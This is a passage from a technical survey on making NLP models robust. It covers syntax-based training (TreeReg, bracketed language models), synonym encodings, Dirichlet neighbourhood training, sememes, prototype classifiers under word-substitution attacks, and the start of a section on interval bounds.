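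Ginn then trained models to detect errors in verb agreement, using examples in which the verb agreed with both its subject and the nearest noun, or with neither. In the test sentences, the verb agreed with only one of the two. For example, "the turtle that loves these happy cats ponders" is correct although the nearest noun is plural. Without pretraining, the Tree Transformer scored 66.1 and BERT 67.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. With pretraining, they scored 66.7 and 65.5. A model that consistently matched the verb to the nearest noun would have got every test sentence wrong, so both designs had learned more than that rule, but the inferred trees made little difference.

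### TreeReg: rewarding tree-like vectors

Nandi and colleagues leave the transformer's architecture unchanged but add a second training objective, TreeReg, based on the idea that a phrase's meaning should depend mainly on the words inside it. TreeReg expresses this idea as a constraint on the angles between vectors. It constrains only about a quarter of the attention heads in one layer, so the others can still learn relationships that do not follow the tree.

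The models are causal, meaning each position can use only the words up to that point. Let hⱼ be the combined output of the chosen heads at word j, scaled to length 1. This vector summarizes the text through word j. For a span of words from i to j, hᵢ₋₁ summarizes what came before, and hⱼ also includes the span. If the span is independent of its context, these two vectors should be at right angles.

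To measure how close they come to this, TreeReg removes from one vector the part that points along the other:

orth(x, y) = x − (x · y)y.

With θ as the angle between them, x · y = cos θ. The squared length of what remains is 1 − 2cos²θ + cos²θ = 1 − cos²θ, so its length is sin θ. This is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The independence score of a span adds two such lengths, one for the boundary before it and one for the boundary after it:

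I(i, j) = ‖orth(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁)‖ + ‖orth(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ)‖.

A term that would reach past either end of the sentence counts as 0.

A parse tree tells the model where to divide each phrase. In "he is very happy now", the phrase "is very happy" divides into "is" and "very happy", not into "is very" and "happy". The score of a division after word q is the sum of the independence scores of its two parts:

s(q) = I(i, q) + I(q + 1, j).

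If p is the correct place to divide the phrase, the loss is

ℓ = log Σ exp(s(q)) − s(p),

where the sum runs over all possible divisions. This is the usual loss for choosing one option from several: minus the logarithm of the probability that a softmax gives the correct one.

Suppose the correct division of "is very happy" scores 3 and the wrong one scores 2. The loss is

log(e³ + e²) − 3 = log(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31,

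which corresponds to a probability of 73% for the correct division. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is

log(e² + e³) − 2 = log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31,

and the probability is 27%. Training therefore pushes the model towards vectors that give the correct division the higher score.

Writing out the terms shows which vectors have to move. With the five words numbered in order, and sin(a, b) for the sine of the angle between the vectors at words a and b,

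correct division: sin(2, 1) + sin(3, 2) + sin(4, 2) + sin(5, 4)

wrong division: sin(3, 1) + 2 sin(4, 3) + sin(5, 4).

The last term is the same in both, so it does not affect the loss. The angle between "very" and "happy" counts twice in the wrong division, so training strongly pushes those two vectors to point in the same direction. It also pushes both of them to point away from the vector at "is".

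TreeReg sums the losses for all the phrases in the parse and adds the total to the language-modelling loss, typically at every tenth training step. A two-word phrase contributes nothing because it can be split in only one place. A model trained this way on BLLIP had an average independence score of 1.29 for real phrases and 0.98 for other spans, compared with 0.66 and 0.65 for an ordinary model.

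TreeReg's extra training target lengthened training by about 25%, not counting the time needed to parse the text. The finished model has the same layers as a standard transformer, runs at the same speed and needs no parser. TreeReg therefore changes only the training objective, but it is meant to give the model the inductive bias of a tree-structured architecture.

### Results with TreeReg

The clearest gains came on the kind of task that McCoy, Frank and Linzen had used. Nandi and colleagues trained four-layer transformers with and without TreeReg, from four random starting points. On question formation, average accuracy for the first word of the question rose from 42.1% to 99.6%. In the tense inflection task, the model changes "my quail upon my peacocks remembered her unicorns" into the present tense and must choose "remembers" to agree with "quail", although "peacocks" is closer to the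 verb. Accuracy rose from 47.2% to 90.4%. Both gains are far larger than the variation between runs. A training signal can evidently lead a transformer to the rule that tree-structured networks learned because of their architecture, at least on artificial sentences.

Nandi and colleagues trained 16-layer models on ordinary text from BLLIP. They added a second grammar test, BLiMP, which checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair. Random guessing would score 50%.

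| Training text | Model | BLiMP | SyntaxGym | Perplexity, similar text | Perplexity, Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLLIP news | ordinary | 72.2 | 71.9 | 21.6 | 49.1 |
| BLLIP news | TreeReg | 74.8 | 80.0 | 22.3 | 44.6 |
| Wikipedia | ordinary | 71.0 | 69.4 | 17.5 | 331.5 |
| Wikipedia | TreeReg | 72.5 | 73.7 | 17.8 | 411.1 |
| Wikipedia and some BLLIP | ordinary | 71.5 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 53.2 |
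| Wikipedia and some BLLIP | TreeReg | 74.1 | 76.7 | 19.7 | 50.8 |

In Sartran and colleagues' 100 runs, SyntaxGym scores had a standard deviation of about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain TreeReg's gain of 8.1 points on BLLIP. The gain depended on correct trees. With randomly generated parses, the SyntaxGym score was 71.8, no better than the ordinary model's. Random parses did raise the BLiMP score, to 73.4, a gain almost half as large as the 2.6 points from real parses.

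Of these results, the Penn Treebank columns of the table come closest to a test on unfamiliar text. TreeReg lowered perplexity by 9.2% when the model had trained on BLLIP, which consists of news prose, as the Penn Treebank does. When the model had trained only on Wikipedia, the Penn Treebank was much less familiar, and TreeReg raised perplexity by 24%. The parses in that experiment still came from BLLIP, so TreeReg shaped vectors for a type of text that the model had never learned to predict. Nandi and colleagues suspect this mismatch caused the increase. When they added one batch of BLLIP text for every 20 of Wikipedia, TreeReg lowered perplexity by 4.5%.

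TreeReg's benefit also appears to depend on how it measures independence. When Nandi and colleagues used the absolute cosine between vectors instead of the sine, the BLiMP score fell to 70.6, below the ordinary model's, even though both measures describe the same angle. The benefit was also much smaller when training started from a pretrained model instead of from scratch. Further training Sheared Llama, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on BLLIP with TreeReg improved BLiMP by 1.2 points and SyntaxGym by 1.6 over the same training without TreeReg.

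### The 41-point gain on inference

*Sneaking Syntax* also claims in its summary that TreeReg reduces losses in performance on adversarial inference tests by up to 41.2 points. For this result, Nandi and colleagues fine-tuned Sheared Llama on MultiNLI, using the parses that come with the dataset, and applied TreeReg to 6 of the 24 heads in layer 16. They then tested the model on two collections, MoNLI and MED, about words such as "not" and "no", which reverse the direction of an entailment. For example, "The man owns a dog" entails "The man owns a mammal", but "The man does not own a mammal" entails "The man does not own a dog". MoNLI consists of pairs like these, and MED has more varied sentences.

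| Sheared Llama | MultiNLI | MoNLI | MED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.5% | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 65.9% | 1.9% | 43.1% |
| After fine-tuning with TreeReg | 68.1% | 43.5% | 45.8% |

By these figures, the gain on MoNLI is 41.6 points, slightly more than the published headline figure of 41.2, which covers only that test. The gain on MED is 2.7 points.

A score of 1.9% is far too low to come from guessing, but it is what one would expect from a model that ignores "not". Such a model would predict that owning no dog entails owning no mammal, and would miss that owning no mammal entails owning no dog. TreeReg made this error much less common. But MoNLI has only two correct labels, entailment and neutral, and the model scored 50.3% before it had learned the task. The TreeReg model's score of 43.5% therefore doesn't show whether it interpreted some of the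 negations correctly or only became less consistent in getting them wrong.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Both fine-tuned models did poorly on MultiNLI itself, worse than Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order. TreeReg might do less for a model that had learned the task properly. Nandi and colleagues report only one score per model here and no run with random parses, although random parses had produced part of the gain on BLiMP. They also give no result on HANS, a more direct test of grammar.

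### Trees at a billion parameters

Brackets more than double the length of a text, so a syntactic language model does more computation per sentence than a words-only model. Some of its advantage could come from that extra computation rather than from grammar. Wang and colleagues controlled for this with pause tokens, meaningless markers inserted after every word. One pause per word makes a text twice as long, compared with about 2.4 times for ordinary brackets. Two pauses make it three times as long, compared with about 3.2 times when every closing bracket appears twice, as in Transformer Grammars.

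They compared 12 configurations, one with words only and 11 with different brackets and attention masks. The 500-million-parameter models were trained on 0.8 billion tokens of BBC news, counting words only. The table includes fine-tuned results for summarization and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

| 500 million parameters | BLiMP | SyntaxGym | Summarization | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 72.31 | 80.88 | 23.11 | 70.54 |
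| One pause per word | 70.85 | 79.00 | 23.42 | 70.26 |
| Brackets | 82.76 | 83.43 | 23.57 | 70.05 |
| Two pauses per word | 72.69 | 78.18 | 23.38 | 68.86 |
| Brackets, closing ones doubled | 83.72 | 80.68 | 23.59 | 68.43 |
| Transformer Grammar masks | 83.32 | 79.55 | 20.67 | 65.55 |

Adding brackets raised BLiMP scores by more than 10 points, while adding pauses hardly changed them, so extra computation does not explain the gain. An outside parser may explain part of it, because the tree models' BLiMP scores sum the probabilities of up to 300 parses that this parser proposed for each sentence. The differences on SyntaxGym are small enough that they could come from variation between training runs.

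On the other two tasks, adding brackets gave about the same scores as adding pauses, 0.15 to 0.21 points higher on summarization and 0.21 to 0.43 lower on BoolQ. Results from models with 100 million parameters give further reason to doubt that grammar helps on BoolQ. The model with brackets scored 68.07 and the words-only model scored 66.70, but a model trained with its brackets in shuffled positions scored 68.08.

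The largest models had one billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Wang and colleagues tested them on 11 tasks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and BoolQ, without fine-tuning.

| One billion parameters | Average of 11 tasks | Average without BoolQ | BLiMP | SyntaxGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 53.20 | 52.66 | 79.65 | 88.01 |
| One pause per word | 55.17 | 54.14 | 80.83 | 86.54 |
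| Brackets | 53.56 | 52.53 | 81.79 | 89.95 |
| Two pauses per word | 55.80 | 55.04 | 80.36 | 86.59 |
| Brackets, closing ones doubled | 55.88 | 54.71 | 80.98 | 89.00 |

Doubled brackets averaged 2.68 points above words only, but this is not clear evidence that brackets help, because two meaningless pauses per word came within 0.08 points of the same average. Doubled brackets were significantly better than pauses on BoolQ, by 4.16 points, and significantly worse on HellaSwag, by 0.94. The other nine tasks showed no significant difference. Ordinary brackets averaged 1.6 points below their control, mainly because they scored 54.10 on HellaSwag and the control scored 63.05.

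The grammar advantage of ordinary brackets over words alone also shrank, from 10.45 points on BLiMP at 500 million parameters to 2.14 at one billion. Wang and colleagues caution that this comparison does not isolate the effect of model size, because the larger models trained on different text, and far more of it. They tested no masked models at the larger size.

### Altered text and parser errors

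None of these experiments with transformers reports robust accuracy under typos, synonyms or a targeted attack. BLiMP and SyntaxGym compare the probabilities of words or sentences, so they do not test whether a model's answer about a text survives a change to its wording. A model could assign every grammatical sentence a higher probability than its ungrammatical counterpart and still judge entailment by counting shared words. The downstream tasks use unaltered text, so they measure only clean accuracy. MoNLI comes closest to testing sensitivity to edits that change meaning, since the two sentences in each pair differ by a single word.

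Altered text may also be parsed incorrectly, a problem for models that rely on parse trees but not for words-only models. Syntax-BERT needs a parse of every input, and Wang and colleagues' tree models received parses of every question and possible answer. Parsers make mistakes even on clean text when it is of an unfamiliar kind. Nandi and colleagues found that Benepar, a widely used parser, scored 94.7 for agreement with reference parses on Penn Treebank news but 87.7 on a collection of questions.

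A typo can mislead a parser further. If "they form a line" becomes "they from a line", the parser may treat "from a line" as a prepositional phrase and leave the sentence without a verb. In a Transformer Grammar, the resulting brackets would change which words each position can use. In Syntax-BERT, they would change many of the 90 masks. The model would then receive both the mistyped word and an incorrect tree.

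It is unclear how often this happens. Wang and colleagues warn that parsing errors may carry over into the model, but they did not measure the effect. The closest evidence comes from Sartran and colleagues, who trained and tested models on deliberately wrong trees, such as ones with the parts of every phrase in reverse order. With these trees, Transformer Grammars scored between 52 and 57 on SyntaxGym, and models with brackets and ordinary attention scored between 53 and 64. A model with no trees scored 69.5. The models clearly could not ignore bad trees, though occasional errors would surely do less damage than trees that are wrong in every sentence.

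TreeReg avoids this risk when the model is in use, because it needs parses only during training. SyntaxGym scores improved even when Nandi and colleagues supplied parses for only 1% of the training text.

Even a perfect parser would solve only part of the problem. "The actor paid the doctor" and "The doctor was paid by the actor" mean the same thing but have different trees, so the model still has to learn to give them the same answer. It also has to learn that synonyms such as "film" and "movie" are alike, because the trees for "a gripping film" and "a gripping movie" show only that the phrases have the same structure.

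## Building in semantic similarity: merged synonyms and prototype classifiers

Designers can also build in information about which words have similar meanings, which parse trees do not show. At the input, they can give synonyms the same code or similar vectors. At the output, they can make the classifier label a text by how close its vector is to those of typical examples. Both approaches assume that nearby vectors have similar meanings, which is only partly true.

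### Pulling antonyms apart

Ordinary word vectors place opposites close together because they occur in similar contexts. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, looked up the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe and found "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the first five. Their remedy, counter-fitting, takes finished vectors and lists of known synonyms and antonyms, and moves the vectors to reduce the sum of three costs. Let d be the distance between two words before the adjustment, measured as one minus the cosine, and d′ the distance after it. The costs are

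antonyms: Σ max(0, 1 − d′)

synonyms: Σ d′

preservation: Σ max(0, d′ − d).

The first loss reaches zero when the antonyms are at right angles, and the second when the synonyms point in the same direction. The third penalizes words that started within a distance of 0.2 of each other for moving apart, so when a word moves, its neighbours tend to move with it. Separating antonyms that started this close lowers the first loss but raises the third.

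Mrkšić and colleagues used 31,828 pairs of synonyms and 12,802 pairs of antonyms, and the adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop. They compared the results with human similarity ratings for the word pairs in SimLex-999. GloVe's rank correlation with these ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Antonyms from WordNet alone raised it to 0.52, while synonyms alone raised it to only 0.46, so most of the gain came from pushing antonyms apart.

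The adjusted vectors still mix similarity with association. The new neighbours of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford", and those of "British" include "London" and "BBC". Each word also still has a single vector for all its senses. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) describes a successor, Attract-Repel, that compares each pair with other words before moving it. It pulls two synonyms together only if some other word in the batch is closer to one of them than it should be.

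### One code for a cluster of synonyms

Even if two words have similar vectors, the rest of the network can still treat them differently. *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) prevents this by replacing all the words in a cluster of synonyms with a single word, their code, before the network processes the text. The encoder goes through the vocabulary from the most to the least frequent word. If a word has no code yet, the encoder looks for up to ten neighbours within a distance of 0.5 among counter-fitted vectors. The word takes the code of the closest neighbour that already has one, or becomes its own code if none has. The encoder then assigns the same code to any of these neighbours that lack one.

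Suppose "good" is the most frequent of three words, followed by "decent" and "adequate". "Decent" is 0.4 from both "good" and "adequate", which are 0.7 from each other. The encoder codes "good" as itself and gives "decent" the same code. When it reaches "adequate", the closest coded neighbour is "decent", so "adequate" also gets the code "good". The network then receives both "the film was decent" and "the film was adequate" as "the film was good".

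Swapping words within this cluster cannot change the answer, whatever network comes after the encoder. If a text contains ten words from clusters of three, the encoder reduces 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions of it to one. However, the network can no longer distinguish faint praise from real praise. That may be harmless when the only labels are "favourable" and "unfavourable", but it would matter for predicting a star rating.

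The example also shows a problem with any clustering of synonyms. A word can be close to two others that are far apart, and if it shares a code with each of them, all three have the same code. The encoder therefore merged "good" and "adequate" although they are further apart than its limit. Limiting such chains would leave some close neighbours in different clusters. If "sufficient" already had its own code, replacing "adequate" with "sufficient" would still change the network's input.

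An attacker may also use a wider definition of synonyms than the encoder does. For vectors of length 1, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875, while TextFooler accepts candidates down to 0.7, so many of its replacements could fall outside the cluster. Wang and colleagues tested their encoder against three other synonym attacks and built every method's synonym sets from the same counter-fitted vectors. They report an effective defence with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but this is weaker evidence about an attacker who uses a different list. The clusters may also contain many words that are not synonyms, since Chiang and Lee found that true synonyms were rare in TextFooler's neighbour lists.

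### What merging costs

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to typos. Its method, RobEn, puts words in the same cluster if they could turn into the same misspelling. An encoding should be stable, meaning that a text and its perturbed versions get the same code, and have high fidelity, meaning that different texts get different codes. These goals compete, since an encoding that gave every sentence the same code would be perfectly stable but useless for telling sentences apart.

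The words "at", "abet" and "about" show how stability and fidelity can conflict. "Aet" could be a misspelling of "at" or "abet", and "abot" could be a misspelling of "abet" or "about". RobEn gives a misspelling the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. The stability cost of a clustering is the average number of codes that a word and its misspellings can receive. The fidelity cost measures how far each word lies from the average of its cluster, weighted by frequency. For a cluster of two words with frequencies p and q, the fidelity cost is 2pq/(p + q), so merging a rare word with a common one adds little to it. Suppose "at" accounts for 60% of the occurrences of these three words, "about" for 38% and "abet" for 2%. Merging "at" with "abet" then adds about 0.04 to the fidelity cost, while merging "at" with "about" adds about 0.47. Jones and colleagues gave stability a weight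 of 0.7 and fidelity a weight of 0.3.

| Clusters | Stability cost | Fidelity cost | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three words separate | 1.04 | 0 | 0.728 |
| "Abet" with "about", "at" separate | 1.02 | 0.038 | 0.725 |
| All three words together | 1.00 | 0.495 | 0.849 |

The second clustering has the lowest total. It loses the distinction between "abet" and "about", but keeps the more useful one between "at" and "about". "Abet" is still unstable because its typo "aet" gets the code of "at".

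Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one typo in every word, as long as the first and last letters stayed the same. This allowed 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable". Most of these versions share a few encodings, so the researchers could check every distinct encoding and calculate the exact robust accuracy instead of relying on an attack to find the worst case. For 66% of the SST-2 sentences, every allowed version had the same encoding.

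| Average over six GLUE tasks | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT trained on random typos | 83.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT with a spelling corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with RobEn | 76.1% | 71.3% (exact) |

The first three accuracy figures under attack are upper bounds, since a better search might find more errors. RobEn therefore gains at least 36 points over the spelling corrector, but its clean accuracy is ten points lower than ordinary BERT's. The loss was 3.9 points on the paraphrase task MRPC and 15.5 on the inference task MNLI.

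How much merging words reduces accuracy depends on how many words must share a code. When Jones and colleagues allowed the attacker only to reorder a word's interior letters, robust accuracy averaged 81.4%. Few words have to share a code under this attack, because two words do so only if they have the same first and last letters and the same letters in between, in any order.

Jones and colleagues suggest that the RobEn framework extends easily to synonym substitution, but they tested it only on typos. Synonyms may be harder to handle than typos, which have an exact definition, because a word's synonyms depend on its sense and context.

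### Training on mixtures of synonyms

Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble (DNE) keeps a separate vector for each synonym and trains the network to give the same answer throughout the region between them. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, replaced each word's vector during training with a random mixture

v = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ,

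where x₁ to xₘ are the vectors of the word and its synonyms, and the weights β are positive and add up to 1. For "good", one mixture might be 0.6 × good + 0.3 × decent + 0.1 × adequate. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how even they are. When α is small, one word usually gets nearly all the weight, so the mixture resembles an ordinary substitution.

DNE must handle the same boundary problem as synonym encoding. At test time it draws 16 mixtures for each text and combines the predictions. If an attacker has replaced "good" with "decent", those mixtures include the synonyms of "decent", some of which are not synonyms of "good". The training mixtures therefore also include synonyms of synonyms, with lower weights. DNE also uses adversarial training, which gradually adjusts the mixture weights towards the mixture that causes the largest error. Because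 each mixture contains several words, a training step moves all their vectors together.

The table shows clean accuracy and accuracy under a genetic attack that swaps in synonyms.

| Training method | LSTM on IMDB, clean | LSTM on IMDB, attacked | BERT on SNLI, clean | BERT on SNLI, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.8% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 19.9% |
| Random synonyms | 89.7% | 8.1% | 89.9% | 27.0% |
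| Adversarial training | 85.6% | 32.0% | 89.4% | 58.2% |
| DNE | 88.2% | 77.2% | 89.3% | 61.6% |

DNE's large lead over adversarial training on IMDB depends on the network. For a bag-of-words model, both methods reached 77.2% under this attack. With BERT on SNLI, DNE led by only 3.4 points.

Zhou and colleagues also removed one component at a time from a version of DNE that scored 75.4% on IMDB under the genetic attack. Accuracy fell to 30.4% without the synonyms of synonyms, to 40.8% without adversarial training, to 62.6% when each step moved only one word's vector, and to 66.0% with a single mixture at test time. Most of the robustness came from the texts and mixtures used in training, so DNE is more a training method than an architecture.

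The test also favours DNE because the defence took its synonyms from the lists that came with the genetic attack. Random mixtures at test time may also help DNE by giving the attacker noisy confidence scores, as with random attention weights.

### Adding basic units of meaning

Another way to show a network that two words are related is to describe each word by its sememes, or basic units of meaning. "Boy" consists of "human", "male" and "child", and "girl" of "human", "female" and "child". HowNet, a dictionary compiled by linguists, describes more than 100,000 Chinese and English words with about 2,000 sememes. Unlike a shared code, sememes show both what two words have in common and how they differ.

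Qin, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sequence Modeling Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks via Sememes*, averaged the vectors of a word's sememes and added the average to recurrent networks in three ways. The simplest method appends this average to the word's own vector. The second adds a gate that controls how much of the average enters the network's state at each word. The third processes the average in a separate recurrent cell with its own forget gate and merges the output into the main memory.

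On SNLI, the separate cell raised the clean accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM from 81.4% to 83.7%. Replacing the sememes with meaningless labels gave 81.8%, and replacing them with WordNet synonyms gave 82.3%, so the larger network does not fully explain the improvement. The effect on robustness was small. A genetic attack succeeded 64.8% of the time against the ordinary bidirectional LSTM and 62.4% against the one with the separate cell. Across four recurrent networks, the best sememe version lowered the success rate by 1.3 to 2.7 points.

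The small effect is understandable, because the network still receives the original word vectors. "Film" and "movie" may have the same sememes, but the network can base its answer on the difference between their vectors. Qin and colleagues also combined the sememes of all of a word's senses, so "cardinal" gets "important", "human" and "religion" whether the text is about a bishop or a cardinal rule.

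### Deciding by distance to typical examples

A prototype classifier applies similarity after the network has turned the whole text into a vector e. It has Q prototypes, P₁ to P_Q, which are vectors that start out random and change during training. The classifier measures the distance from e to each prototype, and a final layer turns the distances into a score for each class:

score of class c = Σₖ w(c, k) × d(e, Pₖ).

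A softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The weights w are learned, so a short distance to a prototype can raise or lower a class's score, depending on the prototype.

Sourati and colleagues train the prototypes and the network with a loss of four terms:

loss = classification + λ₁ × clustering + λ₂ × interpretability − λ₃ × separation.

The classification term is the usual negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The clustering term is the average distance from each training text to its nearest prototype, and minimizing it keeps a prototype near each text. The interpretability term is the average distance from each prototype to its nearest training text. Minimizing it keeps prototypes close to real texts, which people can read to see what each prototype represents. The separation term is the average distance between prototypes, and it is subtracted from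 the loss to favor prototypes that are far apart.

Suppose a classifier has one favourable and one unfavourable prototype, and each class's score is minus the distance from the review's vector to its prototype. A review at a distance of 1 from the favourable prototype and 3 from the unfavourable one has scores of −1 and −3, so the softmax gives "favourable" a probability of 88%. If replacing a word with a synonym moves the review's vector by 0.5, neither distance can change by more than 0.5. In the worst case they become 1.5 and 2.5, and the probability falls to 73%. The answer can change only if the vector moves by at least 1.

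This guarantee covers only the last step, because how far a synonym moves e depends on the network below the prototype layer. An ordinary final layer has a similar property, since its scores also change in proportion to the movement of e. Sourati and colleagues suggest that ordinary classifiers are fragile because they separate classes with flat boundaries. But the points at equal distance from two prototypes also form a flat boundary, so any advantage must come from where training places the boundary or from using more prototypes.

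### Prototype classifiers under attack

Sourati and colleagues compared the two kinds of final layer on BART, ELECTRA and BERT-Medium, a smaller version of BERT. They tuned only the last layer in both versions because the prototype versions failed to converge when every layer was tuned. They tested the models on IMDB, on AG News and on DBPedia, which involves sorting Wikipedia articles into nine categories. They attacked each model with TextFooler, PWWS, BAE, TextBugger and the character-level DeepWordBug.

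They trained prototype classifiers with two distance measures, five prototype counts and three values for each λ, 270 combinations in total. Their main results use the most robust settings. For AG News, the table compares these results with the average over all settings.

| Attack success rate | Ordinary | Prototypes, best settings | Prototypes, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, TextFooler | 76.5% | 62.2% | 76.2% |
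| BERT, TextFooler | 88.8% | 70.5% | 82.1% |
| ELECTRA, TextFooler | 87.9% | 70.2% | 80.0% |
| BART, DeepWordBug | 53.2% | 32.3% | 40.4% |
| BERT, DeepWordBug | 78.0% | 42.6% | 64.7% |
| ELECTRA, DeepWordBug | 89.5% | 34.9% | 50.4% |

With the best settings, the two BERT versions have almost the same clean accuracy, 92.6% for the ordinary one and 92.9% for the one with prototypes. TextFooler's success rates therefore correspond to robust accuracies of about 10% and 27%. The gain is considerable, but the attack still turns most of the prototype model's correct answers into wrong ones.

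Choosing the most robust of many settings exaggerates the benefit, because some settings score well by luck and the ordinary classifier was not selected this way. BART's advantage against TextFooler almost disappears when the settings are averaged. Still, prototypes lowered the attacks' average success rate in 44 of the 45 combinations of network, task and attack, and tied in the other.

The results of the static tests are less favourable. With the best settings, prototype classifiers were more accurate than ordinary ones in 93.7% of the comparisons, but averaged over all settings they were more accurate in only 31.2%. One possible reason for the conflict with the attack results is that some settings produce poor classifiers, which can have a low attack success rate and still do badly on a fixed set of texts. Sourati and colleagues do not report clean accuracy averaged over the settings,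 which would help check this. They also did not run an adaptive attack designed for prototypes.

On the SST-2 part of AdvGLUE, BART's accuracy with a prototype classifier rose from 29.8% to 50.4% with the best settings and to 37.6% on average. This test has 148 examples and two labels, so even the best result is about as good as guessing. ELECTRA's accuracy rose from 44.3% to 65.6%, but its accuracy on clean SST-2 also rose, from 87.6% to 98.5%, so better robustness may not explain the whole gain.

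Sourati and colleagues varied each setting while keeping the others at their best values. Models with only two prototypes had poor robustness, and adding more than a few made little difference. Stronger clustering made the models easier to attack, which is surprising if tight groups around typical examples are the source of the robustness. Sourati and colleagues suggest that strong clustering makes the vectors less varied. The distance measure and the weights of the interpretability and separation terms had little effect.

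### Prototypes compared with more training data

Training an ordinary classifier on altered texts usually helped more than changing its final layer to use prototypes. The extra training beat even the best prototype settings in 71.2% of the static comparisons. On DBPedia texts altered by BAE, ordinary BART scored 55.5%, BART with the best prototype settings scored 65.0%, and ordinary BART trained on additional altered texts scored 84.0%. Averaged over all settings, BART with prototypes scored 56.4%, less than one point above ordinary BART.

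The additional training texts came from the same collection of attacks as the test texts, an advantage this method might lose against an unfamiliar attack. In some cases the additional texts also failed to help. On AG News texts altered by PWWS, ELECTRA scored 73.5% with ordinary training, 71.7% with the additional texts and 85.1% with the best prototypes. A prototype layer needs no altered texts and adds little computation; training with 16 prototypes takes up to 5% longer.

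Ordinary rewording had little effect on either design's accuracy. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased AG News texts, BART's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.6% with the ordinary layer and rose from 93.2% to 93.8% with prototypes. Prototypes thus appear to help mainly on texts that an attacker has chosen to cause errors.

### When nearby vectors have different meanings

A classifier that gives nearby vectors the same answer is robust only if texts with different meanings lie further apart than texts with the same meaning. In *SenTest*, Chavan, Patankar and colleagues (2023) tested this on two sentence encoders they had fine-tuned for classification. They either shuffled all the words in each text or replaced about 20% of them with synonyms. The table gives the results for one encoder, MPNet, with the average cosine similarity between the original and altered texts.

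| Task | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, shuffled | Accuracy, synonyms | Cosine, shuffled | Cosine, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 96.6% | 76.8% | 95.4% | 0.749 | 0.981 |
| Emotion (tweets) | 93.3% | 81.8% | 78.7% | 0.848 | 0.812 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.8% | 85.5% | 93.2% | 0.723 | 0.973 |
| BBC News (topics) | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 0.980 | 0.990 |

On three of the tasks, replacing words with synonyms changed the vectors less than shuffling the words did, as it should. But shuffled news articles still had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the originals, and shuffled tweets were closer to the originals than tweets with synonyms were. Some synonyms may have changed the meaning, since the software often chose them by their vectors and ignored the context. The news result is less of a problem for the task itself, because an article's words usually reveal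 its topic in any order.

The vectors contain more information about word order than these cosines suggest. Chavan and colleagues trained small classifiers to tell from a text's vector whether its words had been shuffled. On TREC questions encoded by MPNet, a single-layer network was right 89.6% of the time, and a method that compares each vector with its nearest neighbours 77%. A prototype classifier also decides by distance, so it may make less use of word order than an ordinary layer, which can give more weight to the relevant parts of the vector. But the shuffling procedure also removed punctuation and capital letters. If the unshuffled texts kept theirs, the classifiers may have detected that difference rather than word order.

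Shuffled text is only a rough test, because it has no definite meaning. Negation is a better test, and *Sentence Smith* and *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* found that newer encoders still have trouble with it. If an encoder places "the film is worth seeing" close to "the film is not worth seeing", a prototype classifier will tend to give both the same label.

Swapped roles are difficult for a similar reason. "The actor paid the doctor" and "the doctor paid the actor" contain the same words, so an encoder that averages fixed word vectors gives both sentences the same vector. A transformer can give them different vectors, but these may be no farther apart than the vectors of two paraphrases. *SenTest* includes neither negation nor swapped roles.

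The tests of prototype classifiers don't cover these cases either. In two of the three main tasks, the classifier assigns a topic or category, which rarely depends on a "not" or on who did what to whom, and none of the attacks is meant to change the correct answer. To check that the attacks had preserved meaning, Sourati and colleagues used another embedding model and found an average similarity of 0.97 between original and altered texts. In a DBPedia entry about Eigrad, a sixth-century saint from North Wales, TextFooler changed "saint" to "street". The closest prototypes were then ones for places instead of people, and the classifier labelled the entry as a place. Sourati and colleagues counted this as an error, although the altered text calls Eigrad a street.

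## Architectures whose robustness can be proved

A proof of robustness must cover every perturbation in a stated set, because a better search might succeed where one attack failed. Testing the perturbations one at a time is rarely possible. If each word in a 20-word sentence has eight synonyms, each position has nine options and the sentence has 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, versions. Testing a million versions per second would take about 385,000 years. Jones and colleagues could calculate RobEn's exact robust accuracy only because most misspelled versions of a sentence shared a few encodings. Without such merging, researchers calculate limits on the network's possible outputs across the whole set. How tight those limits are depends heavily on the network's design.

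### Interval bounds, step by step

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in a network with a range that is certain to contain it. Suppose a classifier reads two words, each represented by a vector of two numbers. For each word it doubles the first number and subtracts the second, and it answers "favourable" if the sum of the results is above zero. The text is "good film", and an attacker may replace "good" with "decent" or "fine" and "film" with "movie".

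| Word | Vector | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| good | (3, 1) | 5 |
| decent | (2, 2) | 2 |
| fine | (2, 0) | 4 |
| film | (0, 1) | −1 |
| movie | (1, 1) | 1 |

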